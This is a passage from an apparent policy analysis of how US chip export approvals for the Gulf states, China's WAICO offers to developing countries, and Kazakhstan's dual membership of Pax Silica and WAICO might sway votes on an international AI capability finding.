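Critics see another possible explanation for the upgrade. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for a 49 percent stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the Trump family had recently started. The president reported receiving $263 million from the sale in 2025.

After the July rule, Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that the royal behind G42 and MGX had also bought that stake. At a House hearing, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the arrangement smelled like "an illegal pay-to-play scheme". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified that he had not discussed chips for the Emirates with Trump family members or World Liberty executives, and called the new status one of the administration's most significant achievements. The White House has denied any conflict of interest.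 Before the November midterm elections, Democratic lawmakers said they would investigate if they won control of Congress.

No public evidence shows that the investment influenced the rule, and the war is enough to explain the timing. But the framework, the matching investment, the break with Huawei, the airstrikes and a business tie to the president's family all favored Emirati officials at the same time. Nobody outside the two governments can say how much each contributed. If a vote had also been part of the exchange, its effect would be just as hard to isolate.

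### Qatar's 300,000 chips

On 23 November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced Washington's largest approval for a Gulf state, agreeing to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, a state company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar that American companies operate. The department published the terms in *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), where "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI. The Qatar Investment Authority, a $550 billion sovereign wealth fund, created QAI in 2025, according to Warner's *Qatar launches $20B AI push to compete with Saudi, UAE* (2025).

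The department valued the exports at tens of billions of dollars. At the price estimated for the 2025 approvals, 300,000 chips would cost only about $8.6 billion, so the department probably assumed newer, more expensive chips or included the servers and networking around them.

The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) compared the approval with the 35,000 chips each that Saudi Arabia and the Emirates received in 2025. That comparison exaggerates Qatar's lead because it omits the separate licenses for American companies in the Emirates. The share for Qatar's QAI is still nearly three times that of Saudi Arabia's Humain, and the Emirati company G42 can buy freely until April.

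Qatar accepted security requirements covering physical access, remote access and customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance. The Commerce Department also noted that in May 2025 Trump agreed to an economic partnership with Qatar worth at least $1.2 trillion, including direct investment in the United States. It did not announce a dollar-for-dollar formula. Qatar's trade minister signed an AI partnership that encourages "reciprocal investments", but the Qatari account gave no sums or timetable, according to Arab News.

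The chips were one of several matters the United States and Qatar dealt with that day. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Qatari prime minister were in Washington for their governments' annual strategic dialogue, and the two countries also signed a memorandum on critical minerals and reviewed a $38 billion plan for defense cooperation. News' *US, Qatar reaffirm strategic partnership at 8th dialogue in Washington* (2026) reports that Rubio thanked Qatar for its mediation and for pledging $30 million to a UN fund for the force fighting gangs in Haiti.

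In January 2026, Qatar had also joined Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI and chip supply chains. On 15 November, eight days before the approval, it took part in the coalition's San Francisco Declaration, which calls for closer cooperation to protect sensitive technologies and strengthen supply chains. None of the accounts describes any of these steps as a condition for the chips.

### What Washington received

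The deals differ in what the Gulf states gave, or what American officials credited them with giving:

| Deal | Investment in the US | Security and China | Military support | Votes or positions in international bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE framework, May 2025 | Matching, dollar for dollar | Pledges to prevent diversion | None reported | None reported |
| First UAE licenses, October 2025 | Plans equal to the value of the chips | Strict conditions on American operators | None reported | None reported |
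| G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Saudi pledge raised to $1 trillion | Security conditions and promises about Huawei | None reported | None reported |
| UAE upgrade, July 2026 | Matching reaffirmed | Export controls praised | Stated reason | None reported |
| Qatar, November 2026 | Part of a $1.2 trillion partnership | Access rules and customer checks | Defense talks the same day | None reported, though Qatar had joined Pax Silica |

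The last column contains no votes because none, in the United Nations or any other body, appear in the published terms or the detailed press accounts of the negotiations. Qatar's membership of Pax Silica is the closest thing to a diplomatic position, but it commits Qatar to cooperate on technology and supply chains, not to vote in a particular way.

Chavez writes that the Emirati and Saudi partnerships could let the United States influence emerging international AI rules, if American technical safeguards built into data centers abroad become the standard that other countries follow. This is an analyst's hope rather than a term of the deals, and it would not require any votes.

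A UN General Assembly vote on 12 February 2026, less than three months after the approvals for G42 and Humain, offers a rough test of whether chip deals win votes. The Assembly voted on appointing the members of its scientific panel on AI, which Washington opposed. The tally was 117 in favor and two against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia therefore either voted for the panel or did not vote, so the chips had not won Washington their support on the only AI question put to a recorded vote that day. But the result was never in doubt, so Washington had little reason to use its influence, and nobody has reported that it tried.

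Membership in China's rival organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is a weaker clue. WAICO was founded in Shanghai in July 2026 and had 37 members by August. Oman was the only one of the six Gulf monarchies to join, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The three states with large American chip deals stayed out. They may have wanted to please Washington, or seen little benefit in an organization whose members mostly have less technology than they do.

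No votes appear in the record, which is some evidence that none were traded, but not proof. The governments have not published the full May 2025 framework, and G42's break with Huawei shows that a concession can matter a lot without appearing in a contract. But officials and other insiders told reporters about disputes over security, money and the president's family, and none of them mentioned a vote. BIS also openly named military support when it could have cited export controls alone. An administration willing to do that would have little reason to hide ordinary diplomatic support, though it would have more reason to hide a vote on a scientific finding, which would embarrass both sides more.

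In the withdrawn draft of March 2026, officials had only considered linking large orders to investment. With the July rule, BIS went further and eased chip controls partly in return for military help.

The Gulf states, however, are unusual customers. They can match billions of dollars of chips with investment, and one of them could fly combat missions, so Washington had more valuable things to ask them for than votes. Most states cannot offer anything similar, so a vote on the council might be the most valuable thing they could trade for chips.

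## China's offers to developing countries

China has aimed its AI diplomacy at states that can't invest a billion dollars in return for chips of the same value, or send aircraft to a war. It offers them training, free models and membership of the new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, but has so far offered very few chips.

### From a UN resolution to an organization in Shanghai

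On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese-sponsored resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building. More than 140 states co-sponsored it, and the United States supported it. The resolution did not require any state to pay for anything, but it showed that Beijing could lead a very large majority on this subject. In September 2024 China published an action plan promising ten training and seminar programs for developing countries by the end of 2025. China and Zambia also formed a group at UN headquarters to promote capacity-building, according to AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* (2026).

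The idea of a separate organization grew out of Xi Jinping's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. SESEC highlights two of the initiative's principles: each state should decide for itself how to use AI, and AI should be a global public good under the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, and Xi repeated the proposal to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. By June 2026 China was stepping up preparations and inviting all countries to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

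No country had formally announced that it would join the global AI cooperation body until 16 July 2026, when 29 signed its founding agreement (Reuters, *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*). AI Central infers that a lot of bilateral diplomacy took place in private. If Beijing offered anything in return for signatures, it probably did so in those talks.

Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, among them Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). A Chinese research center estimated in the summer that the members covered nearly half of the world's land and population. By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reported. They would hold about a fifth of the votes in a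 body where each of the UN's 193 members has one vote.

### What the founding agreement provides

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, reviewed the agreement article by article. The agreement gives WAICO four aims: to make human-centered AI available to all, create an open and non-discriminatory environment for developing it, narrow the gap in access, and deal jointly with the risks. Its functions include capacity-building, aligning members' governance rules and technical standards, and encouraging open-source development. Article 3 limits the organization to civilian AI.

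Another function is to run a platform that matches what some members need with what others can supply. The platform could become a routine way to arrange deals that might accompany a vote. If a Chinese company and a member's ministry met through it and agreed on a data center, outsiders would have no particular reason to connect the deal with a decision in another body.

Any state can apply to join, and the agreement sets no criteria beyond the Council's approval. A member can leave with a year's notice. Members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, which has a separate class for the least developed countries. The Council may also accept money from governments, companies and individuals, as long as the money does not distort the organization's purposes. A rich sponsor could therefore pay much of the budget. Joining need not cost a small state much,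 as is also true of the Whaling Commission.

The Council, where every member sits, makes the decisions. Two thirds of the members must attend. The Council tries to reach consensus, and if it can't, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough. These rules produce the following numbers if nobody abstains:

| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes to pass if only a quorum attends | Votes to pass if all attend | States that can block |
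|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras says 13 votes would carry a decision among 29 members, but 13 is just short of two thirds of 20. A blocking group gets the same result by voting "no" or staying away, whereas in the draft treaty's 15-seat council, staying away was the easier way to block a decision.

The first row matters because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first to do so. The next two states to ratify could form a three-member Council with China. They would help write the rules of procedure, set contributions and approve other countries' applications, and China would need at least one of their votes to pass anything.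 A government that wants something from Beijing could therefore gain leverage by ratifying early.

### Could WAICO make a capability finding?

None of the functions Magliveras lists would let WAICO inspect a model or order a halt. But the Council can set up subsidiary bodies, and Magliveras thinks WAICO might issue legally binding principles without a new treaty. In theory, two thirds of the members could adopt a standard for dangerous capabilities and appoint a working group to apply it.

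The result would be of little use as a halt. It would bind at most WAICO's members, which do not include the United States. China would be restricting its own companies while American ones continued, and it could block a finding it disliked with the support of only 12 other states. A finding about American models would not legally bind the companies that made them. The restriction to civilian AI would also exclude military systems, which rival governments would worry about most.

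WAICO is more likely to affect a capability finding made elsewhere, because its members will meet every year and one of its functions is to build consensus on policy. In a conference of all 193 UN members, WAICO's 38 members would have about two fifths of the votes needed for a simple majority. In the 15-seat Security Council, China and Russia have permanent seats, and the other 36 WAICO members would win about two of the ten elected seats if states won them at random. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa would probably do better than chance.

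Nobody has reported an agreement among the members to vote together, and joining does not commit a state to China's view of any particular finding. The members include Brazil, Belarus, Kenya and Iran, whose governments disagree on many issues. Some of them buy AI chips from American companies.

### What Xi pledged in July 2026

Xi announced the main offers at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after the signing. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) lists what China will provide over the next five years:

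- 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programs for developing countries.
- Centers for cooperation on AI applications with six groups of states: BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, the Arab League, the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the main bloc of Latin American and Caribbean countries.
- Use of MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that runs on AI, by 30 countries.

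The training pledge comes to 1,000 places a year for five years. Spread evenly over the 134 countries of the Group of 77, that is about 37 places per country in total, and some of them will be seminars, not full courses. At an illustrative $10,000 per place, the whole program would cost $50 million, the same as the expected payment to one state from one allotment of chips in the earlier worked example.

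Xi did not make any of the three pledges conditional on joining WAICO. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia did not join, but both belong to the Arab League. India did not join either, but it belongs to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization. Thailand was not among the 37 signatories that SESEC listed, but its prime minister spoke at the opening ceremony and it will share in the ASEAN center. Because membership is not a condition, at least on paper, the pledges look more like the rule-based benefit sharing described earlier than like rewards for signing.

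### How much China has delivered

There is more evidence of promises than of delivery. Chinese companies and agencies have held courses. In a June 2026 article for the World Internet Conference (2026), a researcher at Fudan University writes that China has launched more special training courses for ASEAN, Central Asian and Arab countries since the start of the year. But the number of courses launched doesn't show whether a weather service or a health ministry could run its own models afterwards, which is what capacity-building is supposed to achieve.

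China has a better record on institutions. It proposed WAICO in July 2025, had 29 signatures a year later and ratified the agreement within four months. When SESEC described the organization, it had not settled its leadership and so had no services to offer yet. An opinion article in Asia Times predicts that governments will want to see results before they credit Beijing with closing the gap in access.

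The delivery schedule affects how well China's pledges would work to win votes. A state asked to vote in 2027 would have received perhaps a fifth of what China promised in 2026 to deliver by 2031. Its government will give the promise less weight if it doubts that the rest will arrive. If it expects the rest to arrive however it votes, the promise gives it no reason to vote China's way.

### Training, centers and weather warnings as payments

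Training is the easiest of the three to ration, because Beijing decides how many people to invite and from where. A training place is worth little to a government as a whole, but an official who spends a month in Shanghai may later help write that government's position on AI risk. China may then gain more from the official's contacts and habits of thought than from the government's gratitude.

The cooperation centers are harder to use in this way because China's partner in each case is a regional group. China can't easily exclude one African country from a center for the African Union, but it could influence which capital hosts the center. Several governments might want the building, staff and prestige that the host would get.

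MAZU has a different drawback. It could help Beijing win a vote while the list of recipients is still open, but it would be nearly useless for enforcing the bargain afterwards. Thirty countries will get the storm-warning system and many more could use it, so Beijing can reward a government by adding its country to the list. But switching off the warnings because a government had voted the wrong way would be ugly, and a threat to do so would be hard to believe.

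### Open-weight models

The Chinese offer that reaches the most people, open-weight AI models, is not on Xi's list. During the conference, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Moonshot called it the largest open-weight model ever built and planned to publish the full weights on 27 July. Kimi K3's test scores were close to those of the best closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

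Any state can download the weights of China's open models, so releasing them builds general goodwill but can't reward a particular vote. The releases may still affect how governments view a halt to training. A ministry that relies on free Chinese models and expects better ones would lose the next generation under a halt. That gives it a reason to vote against a finding that could lead to one, even if China offers nothing more.

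A free model is also expensive to run. At one byte per parameter, a single copy of Kimi K3 needs 2,800 gigabytes of memory, the capacity of 35 Nvidia H100s. Those chips cost about $1.1 million at the 2025 price, excluding electricity and engineers' salaries. Further compression would reduce the memory needed and the cost. Many governments could afford the chips, but few have the staff to keep such a system working. So although China can't restrict access to the model, it can ration the help that makes it useful, such as hosting, adaptation to local languages and the supply of chips.

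In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert reactions, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes the popularity of Chinese open models as a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. She also mentions speculation that Chinese companies will not be able to keep publishing their best models, because rising training costs make paid access more attractive and more powerful models are more dangerous to release. She takes Xi's speech as a sign that China is not ready to give up open source yet.

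In the same collection Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, notes media reports that Beijing might restrict access to Chinese open-source models. She can't tell whether the motive is concern about the models' safety or fear of losing know-how. Restrictions would let Beijing trade access for support, approving one country and refusing another, much as Washington does with chips. But models a country had already downloaded would keep working, so Beijing could withhold only newer ones. Xi has also just told the same governments that AI should be open, so a refusal would damage the goodwill that the free models had earned.

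### Chinese chips

If China had enough AI chips, they would be its strongest offer in exchange for votes, because they are scarce and Beijing can choose who gets them. Huawei has shown the Atlas 950 SuperPod, a cluster of 8,192 AI chips designed to work without American semiconductors. China can therefore build a complete system of its own, but it may not have many to spare.

China's known offers abroad have been small, like Huawei's to Emirati customers in 2025. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, enough for about 24 clusters the size of the new one, and that most or all would go to companies in China. Kessler had a reason to give a low figure because he was defending American export controls, and output has probably risen since. But China's manufacturers still lack the best chipmaking machines, which the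 Netherlands does not let ASML sell them, and they are short of the fast memory that AI chips need.

Demand inside China also limits how many chips Beijing can offer abroad. Chinese companies have been renting American chips in Malaysia and elsewhere, and they would have had less reason to do so if Huawei could supply all the chips they wanted. The BIS rule of November 2026 makes such renting harder and will push some of those companies back to Chinese chips. Washington wrote the rule to slow Chinese AI developers, but it will also leave Beijing with fewer chips to spare for foreign governments.

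Even small quantities of chips could be useful. If China set aside 10,000 chips for foreign governments, a twentieth of Kessler's estimate for 2025, and divided them among 20 states, each would get 500. If the chips had as much memory as an H100, 500 of them could hold 14 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3. That would be far too few chips to train a leading model, but a small country could run public services on them.

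A package of chips, a free model and engineers to install both would be a better offer than any one of them alone. Beijing could withhold the chips and the engineers, and the free model would make both more valuable. But companies in nearly 150 countries can buy American chips without a license and run the same Chinese model on them. For those countries, the surplus *S* comes mainly from whatever discount or loan China adds, so Beijing would in effect be paying with money. The package would be worth more in the 23 or so countries where an American license is realistic but not automatic.

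### Which way Beijing would want the vote to go

Xi's speech contains support for both sides of a capability vote. He called for early-warning and emergency systems and said that AI must always stay under human control. Arcesati believes his reference to "loss of control" was his first known mention of that risk in connection with AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, sees a small but meaningful shift. She argues that Beijing treated extreme risks as distant while Chinese models lagged, but now that its models are close to the best, it has to engage with other countries' concerns to be a credible leader. Lu notes that more than 200 researchers and former heads of state have urged the UN to set binding thresholds for AI development.

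But Xi also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, China's usual complaint about American export controls. Beijing could make the same complaint about a halt that preserved the American lead. Arcesati doubts that China's leaders mean the same thing by "control" as Western safety researchers do. An essay published the day before the speech in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal put more emphasis on preserving human judgment and power in general.

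China could more easily use its offers to win votes against a halt to AI training than votes for one. Beijing has told developing countries that their main problem is exclusion from AI, and many of them would see a halt as further exclusion. To win their votes for a halt, Chinese diplomats would have to explain that it affects only the largest training runs and that the models already available would keep working.

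### Development policy or a search for votes

Developing countries want this kind of help, and they raised capacity-building as a core priority in the UN's AI talks. An academic study from June 2026, cited by AI Central, compared WAICO with 15 other AI governance bodies, eight of them Western or like-minded, and found that none of those eight put development at the center of its work. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina writes that protection from exclusion probably matters more to countries without leading AI companies, which is most countries. A government could accept everything on Xi's list for these reasons without owing China anything.

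There is also good evidence that Beijing wants political support. Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in India's World, argues that as Washington withdraws from setting international norms on AI, China hopes developing countries will accept its state-centered approach to governing technology. In Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*, Shinan Hao, who teaches international relations in Shanghai, compares the AI program with the Belt and Road Initiative, which extended China's influence through ports, railways and power plants. Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, though it has reason to distrust an organization that Russia helped to found.

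These writers describe influence over rules and standards, which a country can gain without offering anything in exchange for a particular vote. Costigan comes closer to addressing selective treatment. She doubts that China would put its promises of equality ahead of its political preferences, and gives the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own data to avoid depending on Chinese models. Beijing generally supports national control over AI, but it would hardly support that project.

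China has also asked the UN's scientific panel on AI to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The request makes sense as development policy, since most countries need trained staff more urgently than studies of the most advanced models. It would also change what governments expect from the panel. If the panel ever gained the power to make findings about AI models' capabilities, it would both advise on who needs help and judge whether AI training should stop. States hoping for help might then hesitate to vote against the countries that supply it.

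The two motives are compatible, and we can't tell from the offers alone how much each one matters. Dippel's test of Japanese aid to Whaling Commission members would tell us more, and it could be applied to China's 5,000 training places and 30 weather systems if China publishes which countries receive them and when.

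## Competing memberships and the case of Kazakhstan

Xi Jinping did not make his July 2026 pledges conditional on joining WAICO. A month later, American officials were considering a stricter rule for their own coalition, Pax Silica, and had drafted a letter telling partner governments that membership was incompatible with joining rival initiatives. The letter is the closest anyone has come to tying access to AI to a diplomatic position, although it concerned membership rather than a vote. Kazakhstan had already joined both groups.

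### What Pax Silica members sign and receive

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. Seven states signed the founding declaration: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF.

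The declaration is non-binding, as AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence* noted. In the copy published by the Lithuanian government, the signatories "believe" in reducing excessive dependencies, "seek" approaches to supply chain security and "support" a trusted ecosystem of AI developers, but they do not promise to act on any of these aims.

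*The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pax Silica members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, and that Washington encourages them to coordinate their export controls. Members also get "concierge" help with buying American AI products, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. But their companies apparently can't join the consortiums that sell those products under the American AI Exports Program. Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State who runs the coalition, has added a training program with Stanford University and faster processing for AI goods that members ship through Panama.

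These benefits do not include a chip license. Singapore, a founding member, signed a second Pax Silica declaration on 15 November 2026. The next day BIS put Singapore on the list of places where most companies need a license for advanced chips. Qatar, which also signed, received its chip approval eight days later.

### The AI Opportunity Statement

On 25 June 2026, at the coalition's second summit in Washington, 35 governments, including some that had not joined Pax Silica, signed a looser text known as the AI Opportunity Statement. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the statement, which is about a page long, as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The signatories "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" for AI. They also intend to work together on data centers and to "expand access to AI compute". The statement includes both a position on regulation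 and an offer of compute, but does not make one depend on the other.

Helberg was clearer about the purpose. He said the text reflected the idea that "governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", The National reported. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the signatories as committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, which is stronger than the wording of the declaration they signed.

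The statement does not mention training limits, dangerous capabilities or international bodies. A signatory could vote for a capability finding and argue that a halt would affect only a few very large training runs. But an American diplomat could quote the statement back to that government, and a government that already wanted to vote "no" could cite it as a reason. In the earlier formula, the statement lowers *r*, the reputational cost, for a vote against a finding and raises it for a vote in favor.

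American policy points the same way. The Trump administration opposes working with international governing bodies on AI frameworks but talks to allies about particular harms, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). At a summit in New Delhi that February, its delegation had rejected global governance and offered American AI to partner countries, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Washington would therefore probably seek votes against a finding. If it ever wanted votes in favor, perhaps because a Chinese company had taken the lead, its diplomats would have to argue around a text they had promoted themselves.

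Earlier in June, before the summit, the Commerce Department had made the American company Anthropic disable access to its two newest models for all foreign nationals. A State Department representative told The National that protecting critical technologies was compatible with the coalition's aims. Foreign ministries could still conclude that Washington can cut off access to models as well as chips, even for partners.

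### Kazakhstan joins both

Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports, and the government wants AI to become an export industry too, but the country depends on foreign suppliers for the technology. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200 chips, and the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export license, according to Assel Bitabar's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published in October 2026 by RUSI, a British defense think tank.

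On 25 June, Kazakhstan became the first Central Asian state to sign the Pax Silica declaration and the AI Opportunity Statement. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, expected investment, technology transfer and help developing industries such as semiconductors and minerals processing, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan joins U.S.-led Pax Silica initiative*. That month his ministry also signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-center developer, for a site in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz. The plan is for 100,000 chips and $10 billion of investment.

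Three weeks later, on 16 July, Kazakhstan signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev spoke second at the next day's opening ceremony, ahead of two prime ministers and the UN Secretary-General. By October, Kazakhstan was still the only one of the 25 Pax Silica signatories to have joined WAICO.

Kazakhstan could sign both because the Pax Silica declaration is not binding and signing the WAICO agreement does not ratify it. It could therefore reassure Washington by delaying ratification, without publicly renouncing anything. After ratifying, it would have to give a year's notice to leave WAICO.

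### The draft letter

On 14 August, Reuters reported on the State Department's draft, which officials had addressed to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, including those outside Pax Silica. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," they wrote, and they called signing the Pax Silica declaration "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". They said this commitment was incompatible with initiatives that duplicate Pax Silica but have different expectations, according to a Russian-language summary of the Reuters report by RTVI. The draft does not name China. An American official told Reuters that the message was, in effect, that a country could not have it both ways.

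The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it or whether the wording would change. A week later, the department had still not publicly adopted the position (*Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO*, The Times of Central Asia, 2026). The letter remained unsent on 9 November, according to Allen Alekeyev's opinion article *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (The Astana Times, 2026). No one has since reported that Washington sent it.

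The passages Reuters quoted don't mention a penalty. A government reading them would have to guess whether it risked losing chips, investment or only goodwill. The letter therefore offers nothing new and mainly affects *q*, the state's estimate of the chance that its access depends on what it does. The leak may have raised that estimate a little without committing Washington to anything. Sending the letter would be riskier, because if Kazakhstan ignored it, Washington would have to either punish a mineral supplier or show the other 34 governments that it had been bluffing.

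### Kazakhstan's answer

Kazakhstan has not publicly answered, and its embassy in Washington did not respond to Reuters. On 18 August, four days after the report, its academy of sciences and China's agreed to develop an AI platform for research, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). Neighboring Uzbekistan, which has joined WAICO but not Pax Silica, was more direct. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to its president, said that American companies had the most advanced chips and models, that Chinese open models were much cheaper, and that "we would like to have access to both."

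On 29 September six large American technology companies signed voluntary rules for safe AI at the White House. Tokayev endorsed this "Washington model" on 2 October and suggested it as the basis for a UN treaty, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan to present its vision for international AI regulation at G20*. He repeated the idea at an Asian summit in Baku on 15 October. Alekeyev thinks Kazakhstan has divided its favors, offering support for American norms and a presence in China's institution.

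Tokayev's endorsement is the clearest case of a government with a large American chip project taking a position on AI governance that would please Washington. On the same day, the state telecoms company Kazakhtelecom and Firebird signed an initial agreement to build a data center. The timing is weak evidence of a trade, since the companies had been negotiating since at least June and nobody has reported a link. The endorsement also only partly served the administration, which sponsored the voluntary rules but does not want international bodies writing frameworks for AI.

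By early December Kazakhstan had suffered no reported penalty for its double membership. Construction had begun at Ekibastuz, and the minister plans to open 186 megawatts of capacity in 2027. But Kazakhstan had received no new American concession either. In February its foreign minister offered Washington more critical minerals and asked in return for an end to the Jackson-Vanik amendment, a 1974 law that restricts trade with countries that limit emigration and still applies to Kazakhstan. He also asked for a guarantee for the Caspian oil pipeline, which Ukraine had been attacking. RTVI reported that he got neither.

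### What each side could offer for Kazakhstan's vote

The obvious American offer is a license for the chips at Ekibastuz. At the price estimated for the 2025 Gulf approvals, 100,000 chips would cost about $2.9 billion. If the project is worth 20 percent more to Kazakhstan than its next best alternative, *S* is about $570 million. BIS presumes approval for countries in export group D:1, so if Kazakhstan is still in that group, its government might put *q* at only 0.05. The expected payment would then be about $29 million. If sending a letter raised *q* to 0.25, the payment would be $143 million for the same chips. Firebird would keep part of that value, so the government would get less.

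Washington has offers outside AI that may be worth more to Kazakhstan. Repealing the Jackson-Vanik amendment would take an act of Congress, and a senator told the foreign minister in February that work on it was under way. American diplomats could therefore use the ambassador's tactic with India and predict that Congress would lose interest if Kazakhstan voted the wrong way. Kazakhstan's economy depends so heavily on oil that protecting the pipeline might matter more than any number of chips, but Washington can't order Ukraine to stop attacking it.

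Beijing could offer engineers, training and cheap models. The Chinese company 01.AI has already helped launch Kazakhstan's national language model. Beijing could also offer influence inside WAICO in return for early ratification.

Kazakhstan can bargain because both powers need something from it. It mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 percent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors. An American company also holds 70 percent of a Kazakh tungsten venture whose planned output equals about 15 percent of the tungsten now mined worldwide. Kazakh officials would know that Washington would put its own supplies at risk if it threatened to refuse chips.

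### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) reports that Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. Kazakhstan did not sign, but neither did at least 14 other members, so its absence does not indicate punishment.

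The ten agreed that they should protect sensitive technologies, meaning those that would give hostile actors a military, intelligence or economic advantage, and critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy and communications networks. They also resolved to set up working groups on subjects from regulation to supply chain security, with five proposed so far. The text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints, contains no rule against joining other organizations. The signatories call for cooperation on enforcing their "respective policies", which leaves each government in charge of its own.

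Asked about the declaration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings (VOA, 2026). That same week, the American and Chinese presidents were due to meet in Shenzhen, where their officials planned to work on ways to warn each other about AI safety problems. Washington was thus dealing directly with Beijing while it considered telling smaller states to choose.

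### Condition of access or symbolic text

One reading of these memberships is that they are becoming a condition of access to American AI. American officials wanted this enough to draft the letter, and none of the ten San Francisco signatories belongs to WAICO. An expert quoted by RFE/RL (2026) argues that neither group can stay out of politics, because other governments will inevitably see each one as an attempt to strengthen alliances.

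If this reading is right, votes on a capability finding would follow membership. Most signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement would vote with Washington, and most WAICO members with Beijing. The great powers would win votes early by rewarding states for joining, so no chip deal would need to appear near the vote. Together, the two groups include at most 72 of the UN's 193 members. If states won the ten elected seats on the draft treaty's council at random, each group would hold about two and states in neither group would hold about six. The result would still depend on those states.

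On the second reading, these are symbolic texts that governments sign freely while taking what they can from both powers. The Netherlands signed the Pax Silica declaration but strongly opposes an American bill that would further restrict ASML's sales to China. The Dutch prime minister also helped launch a coalition of companies to reduce Europe's dependence on both powers, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). In February 2026, two months after signing the declaration, none of the other six founding members of Pax Silica joined Washington in voting "no" on the UN scientific panel.

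If this reading is right, signatories would vote according to their own stakes in AI, and a buyer would have to offer something for each vote separately. States that belong to both camps would be the most open to offers, since they could expect one from each side.

The second reading fits the evidence better so far. Washington has not sent the letter, Kazakhstan has kept its projects, and Singapore became subject to a new license requirement despite its membership. The February vote supports this reading less strongly, partly because it came before the AI Opportunity Statement. The balance of evidence could change quickly if BIS refused a license to a state that had just ratified the WAICO agreement. Other governments would then infer, even without a letter, that joining could jeopardize their access to chips.

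Kazakhstan would probably try to avoid choosing. Tokayev wants a UN treaty built on American voluntary rules, which would let him partly agree with both powers. If a finding were contested, his diplomats would have good reason to seek a softer text first, as India did on Iran, and to abstain if they failed.

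## Which states could be swing voters, and what each could be offered

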